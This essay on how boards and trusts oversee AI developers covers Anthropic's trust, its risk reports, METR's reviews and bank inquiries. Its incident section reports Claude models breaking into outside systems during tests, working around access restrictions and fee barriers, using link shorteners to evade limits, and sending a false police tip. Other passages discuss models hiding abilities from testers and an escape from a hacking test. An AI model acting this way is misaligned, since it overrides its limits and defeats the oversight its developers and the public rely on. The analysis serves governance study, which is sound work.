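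Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Founders and employees also defeated OpenAI's directors in 2023, but the staff had to threaten to leave, whereas Anthropic's founders and staff would have a formal way to overrule the trust.

A reasonable argument for some kind of override is that trustees choose their own successors, and a group that nobody can remove may drift from its purpose or make a terrible mistake. But the people best placed to use this override are the executives the trust's directors are supposed to supervise, and employees whose wealth depends on the company. An override that also needed the consent of a court or a public official would protect against bad trustees without giving management so much power.

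### Choosing directors and deciding on a model

Suppose a week before a launch, tests suggest that a new Claude model can hide dangerous abilities from its testers, and the chief executive wants to release it anyway. A majority of the board could stop him. The trustees could only urge the directors they elected to act, or replace them. New directors would have to learn the evidence before voting, and a week is probably too short for that.

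OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, can halt a release itself. Anthropic deliberately left "the decisions of consequence" about powerful AI to its board, and expected the trust to ensure that directors had a reason to consider the public as well as investors. The trustees would stay out of ordinary business. The arrangement resembles Eisenberg's monitoring board, except that the trustees monitor directors instead of a chief executive.

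The trust does receive advance notice of some major actions. One example from loops is the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, presumably so that the trust's directors can prevent it. But a developer releases models far more often than it transfers them to another owner.

The trustees probably cannot go to court over a release either. Only shareholders with a minimum holding can enforce a public benefit corporation's duty to balance interests, and the trust has one share with no economic rights. Unless the trust's private agreements give it another right to sue, its main sanction is replacing directors, which works best over months or years.

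To use this power well, the trustees need to know how the directors have performed. They would need to see what evidence the board had when it made its decisions, which questions each director asked, and whether anyone objected, not only whether a model later caused harm.

Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. In October it had one empty seat and four members: Neil Shah, who runs a health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist; and Ben Bernanke. When Bernanke joined, Anthropic described his leadership of the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis. The original trustees included Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who now sits on OpenAI's safety committee.

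The criticism matters less for the trustees than for the directors they choose. Someone who has led a central bank through a crisis may be very good at recognising directors who will stand up to a chief executive. The three directors the trust had in place in October were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft. They have run large organisations, and Narasimhan knows a business in which products must pass safety trials before they reach the public. But none of them has worked as an AI researcher, so the director best able to interpret a model's safety tests is probably the chief executive who wants to release the model.

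### Who writes the risk reports

Anthropic's safety framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under its May 2025 version, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model was safe enough to release. They had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the trust before going ahead. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the trust.

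Directors thus received the evidence in time to object but did not have to vote. This matters because voting against a proposal is easier for a director than interrupting a decision the chief executive has already made.

According to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company reorganised the policy in 2026 around risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Its own staff write the evidence that others review. In a trial version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues set out the company's case. Two other employees and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed it.

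Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, covers the models the company had on 15 July. Its section on misalignment, which means a model acting on aims its developers did not intend, works much like a safety case. It builds an argument from eight claims, including these:

- Models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide.
- The misalignment Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
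- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
- If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, safeguards would probably limit the harm in most of the ways it might happen.

A director might start with the first claim because the others may depend on it. A model that hides its abilities may also pass the tests behind the other claims. The limitations listed in the section include that models may have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes and may notice more often that they are being tested.

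The report also covers "Model 2", which Anthropic had not released but its staff were using, and which was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Anthropic reviews models before its staff begin to use them. The report has separate sections on changes to how the company governs and reviews these reports, and on Claude's review of the risk assessment. Claude may well find errors in a long document, but directors should not count its review as an independent opinion on whether Claude is safe.

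### METR's reviews

In three of its 2026 reviews, METR agrees that the risk was low but disputes an important part of Anthropic's account.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about AI models automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey was too small and poorly worded, and it found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

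The October review was more critical. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, also thought the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the August report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted its methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

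A director who read only the conclusion would learn that the risk was low but miss the review's point that Anthropic might not have noticed if it had been high. That point should change what the board does next. The argument that risk is low because models have limited capabilities also weakens every time the company trains a more capable one. The directors could ask management which capability would make the argument fail, and require a review when a model reaches it.

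In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed one such trigger, Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had updated its threshold for AI that automates AI research since the previous risk report. Such changes can be reasonable, since old limits often turn out to measure the wrong thing. But if management both revises a limit and judges whether a model has reached it, directors need someone else to check that judgment.

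None of these reviews shows what Anthropic's directors knew. The directors may have read the full risk report and asked the same questions months before METR did. But the reviews do show that a careful reader of the internal report could find serious weaknesses in it. METR's October review relied only on that report, so its criticisms didn't depend on access that directors lacked.

### Evaluators inside the company

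Anthropic could veto publication of the October review and remove any passage, but Jurkovic and colleagues report that it removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. The terms have since improved. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff have desks, company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, though it can still require some redactions.

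Those redactions can be large. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still disclose that there were redactions and describe which important evidence was missing.

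This makes the board more important, because directors can read unpublished material. They could compare METR's full evidence with management's account and ask why the two differ. Anthropic does not appear to have disclosed whether its directors or trustees do this, or whether they meet the evaluators without executives present.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that auditors with such ties would have to step aside. METR also has too few people for the job, in Gyges's view, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Gyges wrote in September, before the arrangement began.

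The last objection is the strongest. Dario Amodei has compared resident evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access. The social ties are also a real weakness, although METR's reviews so far do not read as though the reviewers were afraid of offending friends. Anthropic's board could address part of the problem by reserving for itself, or for the directors the trust elected, any decision to end METR's access or refuse it a document. Management would then have to explain such a decision to people outside management.

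### Incidents the company noticed late

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems in three incidents during hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 test records.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some records, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. Those records contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

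Any director who relied on the July figure would have had the wrong number. The company corrected it within weeks, and its second search was very thorough, but it discovered the gap because an outsider was about to look at the records. Although METR did not find the incident itself, this is some of the best evidence for resident evaluators, because people check their work more carefully when they know someone else will read it.

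The company's report of 9 October describes less serious behaviour. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on what it could fetch. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency and described the effects as minimal. It also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

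Fortune reported in October that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did no harm, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

It is not known when Anthropic's directors heard about the tip. If the company noticed it late, no reporting line to the board could have helped, because management had nothing to report. If staff noticed it early but were slow to pass it on, the fault lay in the reporting. Before choosing a remedy, the directors would need to know how much of the two months was spent on detection and how much on reporting. They could set a time limit for each. For example, monitoring could be required to find, within a day, any message a model sends to a real organisation, and a director could be told within another day if the recipient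 is a public authority.

A report that ranks incidents by damage could also mislead the board, because it could obscure a pattern across incidents that are trivial on their own, such as a spam tip, an unpaid fee and a shortened link. In most of the October cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping, and the same tendency in a more capable model could be dangerous. The judge in Boeing's second case wanted a close resemblance between a warning and the later failure, but directors who want to prevent a failure should look for patterns that a court might not count as red flags.

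### Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceXAI

Other large developers rely on ordinary boards. Their published rules for dangerous models are the 2025 versions of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework*. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, became part of SpaceX in 2026. The table compares these rules with the companies' voting arrangements and board committees.

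| | Board committee closest to AI risk | Independence of directors | Controlling shareholders | Board's stated role in a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Alphabet) | Audit and compliance | Most are independent | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold about half the votes | None; internal councils review dangerous capabilities |
| Meta | Audit and risk oversight | Most are independent | Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes | None; senior leaders decide |
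| Microsoft | Environmental, social and public policy | Nearly all are independent | None | None; executive officers or their delegates decide |
| SpaceXAI | None named in xAI's framework | Board includes long-standing investors in Musk's companies | Elon Musk holds a majority of the votes | None |

None of the four frameworks gives directors a vote on releasing a model. Boards can still vote, and might well discuss a very dangerous model before launch, but management decides whether to raise the question. If a director learns of a launch only afterwards, management has broken no rule by not consulting the board.

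Microsoft's board is the most independent by the usual measures, and investors could vote its directors out. But Microsoft's framework leaves release decisions to executives, as Meta's does. None of these companies has a strongly independent board with a defined vote on releases.

Controlling shareholders make a bigger difference when directors and management disagree. If Meta's directors blocked a model that Zuckerberg wanted to release, he could replace them at the next shareholder vote. The trust's clearest advantage over an ordinary board is that Anthropic's founders could not remove the trust's directors with their 50.1% alone, though they might with their employees' help.

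Developers also differ in whether they undergo outside review. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a trial early in 2026 in which METR assessed the danger from AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, but METR does not list Microsoft or SpaceXAI as participants. Directors at companies without such reviews may have no detailed account of the company's models except management's.

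### Ethics boards and other special bodies

Proposals for special bodies to oversee AI developers are older than Anthropic's trust. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) considered a group that would advise or restrain a developer without replacing its directors. They identified five design choices: what the group is responsible for, whether it sits inside the company or in a separate legal entity, who its members are, how it makes decisions and whether they bind the company, and what resources it has. Its tasks might include advising the directors, overseeing releases and receiving whistleblowers' complaints.

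Unlike the trust, an ethics board of this kind could judge an individual model. It could also give directors a second source of technical advice, which Anthropic's board seems to need. But directors can easily ignore an ethics board that only advises, and one that can block a launch takes over part of their job while they remain legally accountable for the outcome.

Two earlier attempts at ethics boards went badly. In 2019 Google announced an outside council on AI ethics and dissolved it about a week later, after employees protested about one of its members. The ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, advised against a limited trial of Taser-armed drones. In 2022 the company announced plans for such drones anyway, and nine members resigned. Axon then paused the project. The members had no power to stop it, but by resigning they alerted the public that something was wrong, which an internal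 vote would not have done.

A sceptic can reasonably ask why a company needs a special body when it could appoint independent directors with a vote. Extra bodies take up time and can blur responsibility. If a model causes a disaster, the trustees can say the board decides, the board can say it relied on management, and management can say everyone received the risk report.

The main argument for the trust is that an ordinary board depends on the people who elect it. Investors or founders can replace independent directors who refuse too many profitable launches. Trustees who own no shares can protect such directors, which is valuable if the trustees are willing to do it. The case for a special body is much weaker if it has no power to protect anyone or refuse anything.

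### A trust without a public conflict

Critics also object that the trust has never visibly opposed Anthropic's founders. No public record shows it removing a director over safety, or a director it elected voting to delay a model against the chief executive's wishes. Until something like this happens, the trust's powers show what Anthropic promised but don't show whether the trustees would use them.

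The objection is right about the evidence, but the lack of conflict has several possible explanations that would look the same in public. The founders may share the trustees' aims. They may drop plans that they expect the trust's directors to oppose, in which case the trust is working. Or the trustees may be too polite, too busy or too poorly informed to object.

If Anthropic's trustees replaced directors to stop a release, they could face a revolt like the one at OpenAI and would need to prepare for it better than OpenAI's directors did.

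The trust can be judged on smaller tests before it faces a serious conflict. The trustees could publish their agreement, including the majority needed to overrule them. They could fill empty seats quickly and choose at least one director who can question a safety test without help from management. Each year they could also disclose whether they had received every risk report before a major release and whether their directors had asked for any changes. The trust would still be untested in a serious conflict, but outsiders would have some reason to expect it to be ready.

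## How inquiries, ratings and shareholder votes assess boards

Courts decide only whether directors broke particular duties. Regulators, investigators, investors and rating organisations can also assess whether a board did its job well. Investigators usually see the board's papers and question its directors, while investors and rating organisations rely mostly on what the company publishes. The most detailed inquiries into boards examined two banks and a casino, but an investigator could use the same methods to assess a board that oversees AI.

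### Commonwealth Bank's red reports

By 2017 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia had been through a decade of scandals, including mis-sold loans and an outdated definition of a heart attack in its insurance policies. That year the government's financial crime agency took legal action against the bank over its controls against money laundering. APRA, which supervises Australian banks, appointed a panel of three to find out what had gone wrong with the bank's governance.

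*Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia* (Laker, Broadbent and Samuel, 2018) reports the findings of a panel that worked for just over six months. The panel's team of APRA staff and consultants interviewed more than 90 people and reviewed over 10,000 documents, including board papers and minutes. It also surveyed nearly 10,000 employees, about 6,000 of whom replied.

The panel worked backwards from a few failures, and its account of money laundering is the clearest. Internal auditors gave the bank's controls a "Red" rating, the most serious, in 2013, 2015 and 2016. The third report warned that significant problems from the first two remained. The panel then looked at what the board's audit committee had done about them:

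- Apart from the chair, members rarely if ever asked for the full reports. They relied on a summary that the chair and the auditors presented.
- The managers responsible for the problems did not normally have to explain themselves to the committee.
- The committee received no regular figures on missed deadlines for fixing problems.
- When it discussed the 2015 report, it did not formally alert the board's risk committee. Money laundering became the top operational risk in that committee's papers only in November 2016.

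This explains how the same warning could come up three times without much effect. Interviews showed, as the minutes could not, that directors and senior managers thought the bank's governance was very effective. Some called the audit committee "slick" and "world class".

The panel also compared the committee with those at similar banks, where members normally received detailed reports and figures on overdue repairs. This comparison guards well against hindsight bias, because the other banks had adopted these practices without knowing what would happen at Commonwealth Bank.

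The panel's broadest conclusion, that financial success had "dulled the senses of the institution", is harder to establish than the fact that reports went unread. The panel's report does not compare the bank with an equally profitable one whose directors stayed alert. Complacency was also an obvious explanation for anyone to offer by the time of the interviews.

APRA could act without proving that any director had broken the law. It required Commonwealth Bank to hold an extra A$1 billion of capital, a cushion against losses, until the bank had dealt with the recommendations (APRA, 2018). The bank also gave APRA a legally enforceable promise to deal with them. An outside firm published thirteen reports on the bank's progress, and the bank announced that it had completed the plan after about three years (Commonwealth Bank, 2021).

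An inquiry into the insurer's claims software could start with a sample of wrongful refusals and find out when a tester or complaints handler first noticed the problem. It could then follow that warning through each draft and summary until it reached the directors or disappeared.

### A number missing at Wells Fargo

At the American bank Wells Fargo, employees under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts that customers had not asked for. After regulators penalised the bank in September 2016, its independent directors appointed a committee of four from among themselves to investigate, with help from a law firm. The resulting *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) draws on 100 interviews and a search of more than 35 million documents.

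In May 2015 the board's risk committee wanted to know how many employees the retail bank had dismissed for improper sales. A draft paper gave the figure as about 1% of staff. Internal investigators had counted 1,229 departures in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014. Managers and lawyers removed the 1% figure during a call before the meeting. The directors heard only that one investigation had led to 230 dismissals.

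Everyone interviewed who had been on the call said they could not remember why the figure was removed. The investigators concluded from emails that the retail bank's risk officer had probably argued, with support from Carrie Tolstedt, the head of the retail bank, that the figure was unreliable. They could not have established this from the interviews and the final board paper without the drafts.

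They also used the bank's data to look for a cause. The share of new accounts that customers funded fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, as the sales targets became harder to meet. It recovered after the bank began to ease the targets and pay more attention to sales practices. Other things changed too, but the pattern supports the finding that the problem was the sales system rather than a few dishonest employees.

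The directors criticised themselves less harshly, concluding that the board should have centralised risk management sooner, demanded more detailed plans from management and pushed the chief executive harder to replace Tolstedt. Bloxham (2017) objected in *Here’s How Wells Fargo’s Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers* that the investigation largely ignored the board's central role.

The committee's membership gives this objection some force. According to a California State Assembly paper, one of its four members, Enrique Hernandez, also chaired the board's risk committee. The investigation's report describes him several times as questioning management vigorously. Other witnesses supported this, and it may well be true, but he was helping to oversee an account of his own conduct. The board also hired a crisis communications firm to manage the report's release, according to American Banker's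 *Report that cleared Wells Fargo board of misconduct gets a second look*.

The report's chronology slightly weakens the directors' defence. They learned only in September 2016 that the bank had lost about 5,300 employees over improper sales in five years. But the audit committee had received figures in May and July that added up to 2,770 for 2014, 2015 and the first five months of 2016. Some directors therefore knew months earlier that 230 was far too low.

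Boards can give their investigators excellent access, but they also choose the investigators and decide what to publish, as OpenAI's board did with WilmerHale's review. After a serious incident at a frontier developer, an inquiry would be more credible if a regulator chose the investigators and received the full report.

Wells Fargo's board dismissed five senior executives and cancelled or took back more than $180 million in pay. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve, which supervises large American banks, barred the bank from growing until its governance improved, and the limit lasted until 2025. The bank also agreed to replace four directors in 2018.

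### Star's board, criticised but not liable

In 2021 the casino regulator in New South Wales appointed a barrister, Adam Bell, to decide whether Star was fit to run its Sydney casino. NICC's *2022 Bell Review of The Star* lists 46 days of public hearings. Bell found Star unsuitable and, according to the NSW Government's *Report on the implementation of recommendations from the Independent Review* (2023), found that managers had misled Star's banks and had not told the board about key risks. The regulator fined Star A$100 million, suspended its licence and appointed a manager to run the casino.

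Bell was kinder to the non-executive directors, whom he called "well qualified, well intentioned and highly experienced". He thought it a paradox that such people had presided over a dysfunctional culture. In *More hard questions from directors, less soft-soaping may have caught falling Star*, MacDonald (2022) complains that Bell let the directors off without explaining the paradox. The head of the casino regulator said the directors "didn't have a clue".

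ASIC later lost its court case against all seven non-executives, but the judge, Michael Lee, still criticised their work. He wrote that the minutes did not show directors "actively pressing management with difficult questions" (quoted in Mallesons' *Section 180 in action*, 2026). He named one exception, a director who had questioned how Star decided to give gamblers credit.

These judgments are compatible. *ASIC and The Star* (Hanrahan, 2026) explains that the court could decide only whether each director had committed the specific failures ASIC alleged, not whether the board performed well overall. ASIC's case against the executives also made its task harder, because it gave the non-executives a good reason for not having acted.

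*ASIC v Bekier* (Halstead, Brolsma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the former chief executive received a penalty of A$700,000 and a six-year ban from managing companies, and that the former general counsel received a penalty of A$400,000 and a seven-year ban. Mallesons reports that both are appealing.

Winning in court therefore doesn't show that a director did the job well. Investors don't need proof of a legal breach to vote against re-electing a director, and could reasonably do so if the board's minutes show years of silence on AI risk.

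### Votes against directors

Shareholders in most large American companies vote on directors every year. Many take advice from Glass Lewis or ISS, which work mainly from public documents.

Glass Lewis introduced a policy on AI for 2025. It expects companies that build or use AI to give "clear disclosure" of the board's role in overseeing it, according to Perkins Coie's *Glass Lewis Voting Policy Changes for 2025*. Glass Lewis will not normally withdraw its support from a company just because it discloses little. But if poor oversight of AI has caused material harm to shareholders, Glass Lewis examines which directors were responsible and how the board responded, and it may recommend voting against them. The policy was still in place in August 2026, when it appeared in Weil's *Glass Lewis Policies Affecting Directors Summary Chart 2026*.

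The test depends on harm to shareholders, so an attack on hospitals that cost the developer nothing might not count against its directors. The policy also applies only after the damage is done. Glass Lewis is stricter about environmental and social issues, where it can recommend voting against a large company's directors simply because the company hasn't explained the board's role. Applying that rule to AI would put pressure on boards earlier, although some companies would do no more than add a sentence to a committee's charter.

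Paul, Weiss' *Glass Lewis Releases 2026 Benchmark Policy Guidelines* (2025) reports that Glass Lewis will replace its single set of recommendations with four from 2027. The same board could therefore receive support under one set and opposition under another.

The vote at Wells Fargo shows how investors can use a detailed public account of a failure. Glass Lewis opposed six of the twelve continuing directors and ISS all twelve, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017). The two advisers had much the same evidence but disagreed about how many directors to blame.

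Shareholders re-elected every director, but Hernandez received only about 53% of the vote and Stephen Sanger, the chair, about 56%. Directors of large companies usually get well over 90%. Sanger retired from the board at the end of the year. A result like that is humiliating, but directors can't learn from it what to do differently, because shareholders don't give reasons on the ballot. It would matter even less at a company with a controlling shareholder, such as Meta.

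### Shareholder proposals on AI

Shareholders can be more specific by putting a proposal to a vote, though in the United States most proposals are only advisory. In 2024, about 37% of votes at Apple and 43% at Netflix supported requests for a report on the company's use of AI and its ethical guidelines. Proposals to change how the board worked received much less support that year. About 10% of votes at Amazon supported a new board committee on AI, and about 7% at Alphabet supported adding AI to the audit committee's charter.

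Investors seem much more willing to ask for information than to redesign a board, which is sensible given how little they know about how the board works. Alphabet's figure understates support among ordinary investors. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about half the votes, and if they opposed the proposal, about one in seven of the other votes went in favour.

Vote counts miss some of the proposals' effect, because shareholders often withdraw a proposal once the company agrees to part of it. The counts are also becoming harder to compare from year to year. In November 2025 the SEC largely stopped ruling on companies' requests to leave proposals off the ballot, which gives companies more freedom to exclude them. Fewer votes on AI would therefore not necessarily mean investors had lost interest.

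### What a safety index can grade

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index that gives developers letter grades. Its December 2025 edition covered eight companies. Staff collected evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, and outside experts used it to assign the grades. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+.

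One of the six areas, governance and accountability, includes whether the company's legal structure lets it put safety before profit and whether employees have a good way to report dangers. The evidence comes from public documents, news reports and the companies' answers to a questionnaire.

The index is useful for comparing what companies have promised, and it includes Chinese developers about which outsiders otherwise know little. But a company can improve its grade by publishing a better whistleblowing policy, even if its employees are still afraid to use it. Experts reading public documents also cannot tell whether OpenAI's safety committee has ever delayed a model, or whether Anthropic's trustees have questioned a director they appointed. METR's reviewers have seen far more than public documents, but they were assessing Anthropic's risk reports, not its board.

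An index could partly solve this problem by giving two grades, one for a company's published rules and one for evidence that it follows them. Many companies would have to receive "not known" for the second. That would be more honest than a single grade and would give them a reason to disclose more.

### Judging a decision after the result

Anyone who investigates a failed board already knows what went wrong, and knowing an outcome makes it seem more likely to have happened, an effect called hindsight bias. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People who did not know the result put the chance of a British victory at about 34% on average, while those who had read that the British won put it at about 57%. In follow-up experiments, knowing the result still influenced people who tried to answer as if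 they did not know it.

Outcome bias is a separate error that can occur even when everyone knows the odds. In a 1988 paper, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described a doctor who goes ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. People rated the doctor's thinking more highly if the patient lived than if the patient died, although the doctor knew the same things in both versions.

Later studies replicated both effects. Chen and colleagues (2021) found hindsight bias again using Fischhoff's materials. Aiyer and colleagues (2023) repeated Baron and Hershey's first experiment with nearly 700 people and found a larger effect than the original. The effect appeared even among people who said that outcomes should not count.

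An experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) comes closer to judging a board. When people were asked whether a city should pay for a precaution against floods, 24% said it should. Among others who were told that the city had not paid and that a flood had followed, 57% found the city negligent. Asking people to guard against hindsight made little difference, so an inquiry needs safeguards beyond a promise to be fair.

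An outcome is weak evidence of how careful a board was. Suppose half of all boards are careless, and that serious AI failures happen to 12% of careless boards and 4% of careful ones. After a failure, the chance that the board was careless rises from 50% to 75%. Without a failure, it falls only to about 48%. An investor who knows nothing else is right to become suspicious after a failure, but should be hardly reassured by a year without one. Once investigators have the board's papers and minutes, they can judge its care directly and should give the outcome much less weight.

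They could protect themselves from both biases by following a fixed order:

1. Choose the date of the decision and set aside everything written later.
2. Read the whole board pack as the directors received it. At Star, some of the relevant information was in appendices, according to Clayton Utz's *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result*. A warning there looks obvious to someone who already knows to search for it.
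3. Give the papers to experienced directors who do not know the result, mixed with papers from companies where nothing went wrong, and ask what they would have approved or questioned.
4. Find out what similar boards were doing at the time.
5. Only then look at what happened, and ask which important facts the board lacked and whether it had any reason to ask for them.

Inquiries rarely take the third step. It is expensive, and it would not work for a case as famous as OpenAI's in 2023, because any reviewer would recognise the case. But a regulator could use it for the insurer's claims software.

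Ashurst's *When Management Fails the Board* (2026) describes how ASIC argued that Star's directors should have asked for certain background checks because of what the checks would have revealed. Justice Lee rejected this reasoning because the results of a check cannot show that a reasonable director would have asked for it.

Commonwealth Bank's audit committee would be judged poorly even under Lee's rule. Its members knew from the summaries that auditors had given the same controls the worst rating more than once. This gave them a reason to ask for the full reports, whatever those reports contained.

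For AI, the date of the decision matters even more, because what a careful director should know can change within weeks. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a hacking test. A director at another developer who approved a similar test in June might be excused for not asking whether the model could reach the internet. By September, OpenAI had publicly explained the escape, and the question would have been obvious.

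### Evidence for each kind of failure

A board can fail in several ways that need different remedies, so investigators should also establish how it failed. For example, new directors will not help much if managers keep deleting figures from board papers, and improving the papers will not help if directors ignore them.

| Failure | Evidence that would establish it | Evidence that would count against it |
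|---|---|---|
| No reporting system | Agendas, committee charters and board packs over several years contain nothing regular on the risk, and staff can name no route to the board | A committee received reports on the risk, even poor ones |
| Warnings filtered out | Earlier drafts or staff emails contain a warning that the final board paper omits or softens | Directors received the same warning from another source, such as an auditor |
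| Warnings ignored | The paper reached directors and was clear, but minutes, emails and later budgets show no question or action | Directors asked for a plan with a deadline and checked whether management met it |
| No independence | Directors depend on the chief executive for money or their seats, or management chose their advisers, and they gave way on decisions where they had doubts | Directors refused or changed important proposals against management's wishes |
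| No recorded reasons | Minutes give only the result, and directors' notes and emails from the time do not explain it | Notes or emails written before the outcome set out the reasons and objections |
| A decision that could not be enforced | The board made a valid decision, but executives, staff or investors forced it to retreat, and directors had no plan for their resistance | Directors had a replacement ready and had secured the support they needed, but something unforeseeable intervened |
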